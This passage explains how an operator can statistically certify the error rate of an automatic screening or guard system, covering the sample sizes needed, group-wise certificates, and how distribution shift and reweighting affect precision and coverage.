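The simplest case is a sample with no errors. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance that all n automatic verdicts in the sample were correct would be 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 29, so 29 correct verdicts with no errors are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. Concluding that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299.

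Real systems make some errors, so they need more labelled verdicts. Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labelled automatic verdicts for an 80% chance of earning the 10% certificate. If the operator wants separate certificates for 50 groups, such as 50 policy categories, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407, because 9% is hard to distinguish from 10%.

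A certificate covers only the error rate that the operator chose to measure. When harm is rare, even a guard that passes everything can meet a strict limit on wrong verdicts, so an operator who wants to limit the miss rate needs a sample of harmful requests.

The guarantee also requires the operator to fix the scores, the groups and the order for testing cutoffs before drawing the sample. The sample must come from the same distribution as the traffic. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the distribution changes, again in intent classification, not safety screening. Their target was at least 90% precision, the share of automatic answers that are right. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision with the old cutoffs was only 75.3%.

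Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix of requests can correct this kind of shift. With the exact proportions, precision recovered to 0.935, but coverage was only 45.5%. When the researchers had to estimate the proportions, coverage was 68.7% and precision was 0.867, below the target. Guard operators would usually have to estimate them too, since nobody knows exactly what share of traffic each kind of attack makes up.

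Reweighting can't help when the inputs look the same but some confident answers that were right become wrong. This kind of shift is closer to the problem of confident misses. At a 5% shift, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 with 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no run received a certificate even with fresh labels, so the system had to defer every case.
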